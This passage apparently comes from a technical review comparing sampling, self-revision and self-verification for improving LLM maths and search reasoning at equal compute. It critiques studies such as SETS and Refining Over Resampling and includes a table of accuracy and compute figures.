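At equal compute, best-of-N with short answers and a trained verifier also beat longer answers from s1 on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024. s1 is a 32-billion-parameter model that was trained on a Google model's reasoning and uses budget forcing to extend its reasoning.

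These results favour sampling over revision learned by imitation. They may not apply to models that learn to revise through reinforcement learning, which belong to the stronger group in the theorem. Best-of-N also used a separately trained verifier, which may account for some of its advantage over revision.

*SETS* (2025) combines sampling and revision by generating several answers, having the same model check and correct each one over several rounds, and then taking a vote. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, this did better than the baselines at the same average number of output tokens per question, and it kept improving after plain voting had levelled off. It gained little where the model was poor at checking itself, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered LiveBench reasoning questions.

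This comparison favours revision in two ways. For each budget, *SETS* plots the best test accuracy reached by any combination of settings. A method with more settings to adjust has more chances of a lucky result, and SETS can vary both the number of samples and the number of rounds. The comparison also counts only output tokens, which leaves out the compute a model uses to read a solution before checking it.

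*Refining Over Resampling* reports larger gains, but its method used 104 model calls per problem, compared with eight for an ordinary majority vote. Bilal and colleagues drew eight solutions per problem and put each through four rounds of revision. In each round, the model continued or rewrote the solution, critiqued it and corrected it. The system took a majority vote after the final round.

The table gives average accuracy over five maths test sets. "Best-scored" means the solution a separate reward model scored highest. The last column is a rough estimate from the compute differences the paper reports, assuming each sampled solution takes as much compute as a greedy one.

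| Model | Vote over 8 | Best-scored of 8 | Vote after revision | Compute, relative to vote over 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 42.2% | 44.6% | 6× |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 15.0% | 25.7% | 34× |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 29.5% | 21× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 23.3% | 24.9% | 23× |

Bilal and colleagues did not test a vote over roughly 50 to 270 solutions, which would have used as much compute as revision. They report the accuracy gained per unit of extra compute, but acknowledge that this is not an equal-budget comparison. Their results show that revision can improve a fixed set of eight solutions, but not that it uses compute better than drawing more solutions.

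The largest gain from revision was on MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 29.4% to 58.0%. Most of that gain didn't come from self-critique, since accuracy still reached 55.6% when the researchers removed the critique step. The later passes may mainly have completed unfinished solutions or fixed their format. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the version of this model trained to follow instructions reached 52.2% on the same test with an ordinary vote.

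Individual revisions were also unreliable. For some models and rounds, they made more correct answers wrong than they fixed. Many of these errors didn't change the vote because they seldom affected most of the eight solutions at once. In the triangle problem, one solution that was correct after three rounds became wrong in the fourth, but the vote still returned 28° because five of the eight were right. A system that revised only one solution would have no vote to correct such an error.

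There is less evidence for recent models. In the small test by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved only four more problems when it chose among three answers than when it revised one.

### Can a model catch the mistakes it tends to make?

The main objection to self-verification is that a model can miss a mistake because of the same misunderstanding that caused it. The low recovery rates that Phan and colleagues found for natural mistakes fit this objection, as do the small gains that Lu and colleagues found from self-verification.

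Suppose that out of 100 answers, 70 are right, 20 contain careless slips and 10 rest on a misunderstanding. The model's own check accepts every right answer, catches 80% of the slips and misses every misunderstanding. Of the 84 answers it accepts, about 83% are right. Repeating the check can raise this to at most 87.5%, by catching the remaining slips. If an outside verifier then screens the 84 answers instead, accepting every right one and catching half of the remaining slips and 80% of the misunderstandings, the share rises to about 95%.

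Drawing more samples helps only when some of them avoid the misunderstanding and the system can pick those out.

A model can check its answer in a fresh context, where it sees only the question and the finished solution. This keeps its earlier reasoning from leading it back to the same conclusion, but it still has the same knowledge and tendencies. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model checked its solutions in separate calls, and its verdicts did not improve the vote. Verdicts from the same kind of call helped after training, so a fresh context alone was not enough for this model.

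Tools can supply information the model lacks. Running a program can reveal a bug the model would overlook, and a web search can correct a false belief. But the model still has to use the tool well. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) examined MMSearch-R1, an agent that answers questions about images with the help of web searches. In a sample of 2,000 questions, the agent failed to search when it needed to in over 10% of cases, and nearly 45% of the results it retrieved were irrelevant. Even when the results contained relevant evidence, it answered incorrectly over 28% of the time.

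A verifier from another model family can catch some of these mistakes. Sathish and colleagues had GPT-5 remove poor search queries and select useful passages, without seeing the correct answers. Accuracy consistently improved, even though the smaller model still wrote every answer. But GPT-5 is also much stronger, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from using a different family.

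Because calling GPT-5 for every question is expensive, they then trained a small agent, based on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, to do the filtering itself. During training, GPT-5 was given the correct answer and labelled which queries and passages were useful. The agent was rewarded for matching those labels only when its final answer was also right. After training on 5,000 examples, it filtered its own search results without GPT-5 and improved on several test sets. Training on an outside verifier's judgements in this way reduces the errors that the verifier can detect, but not those that both models miss.
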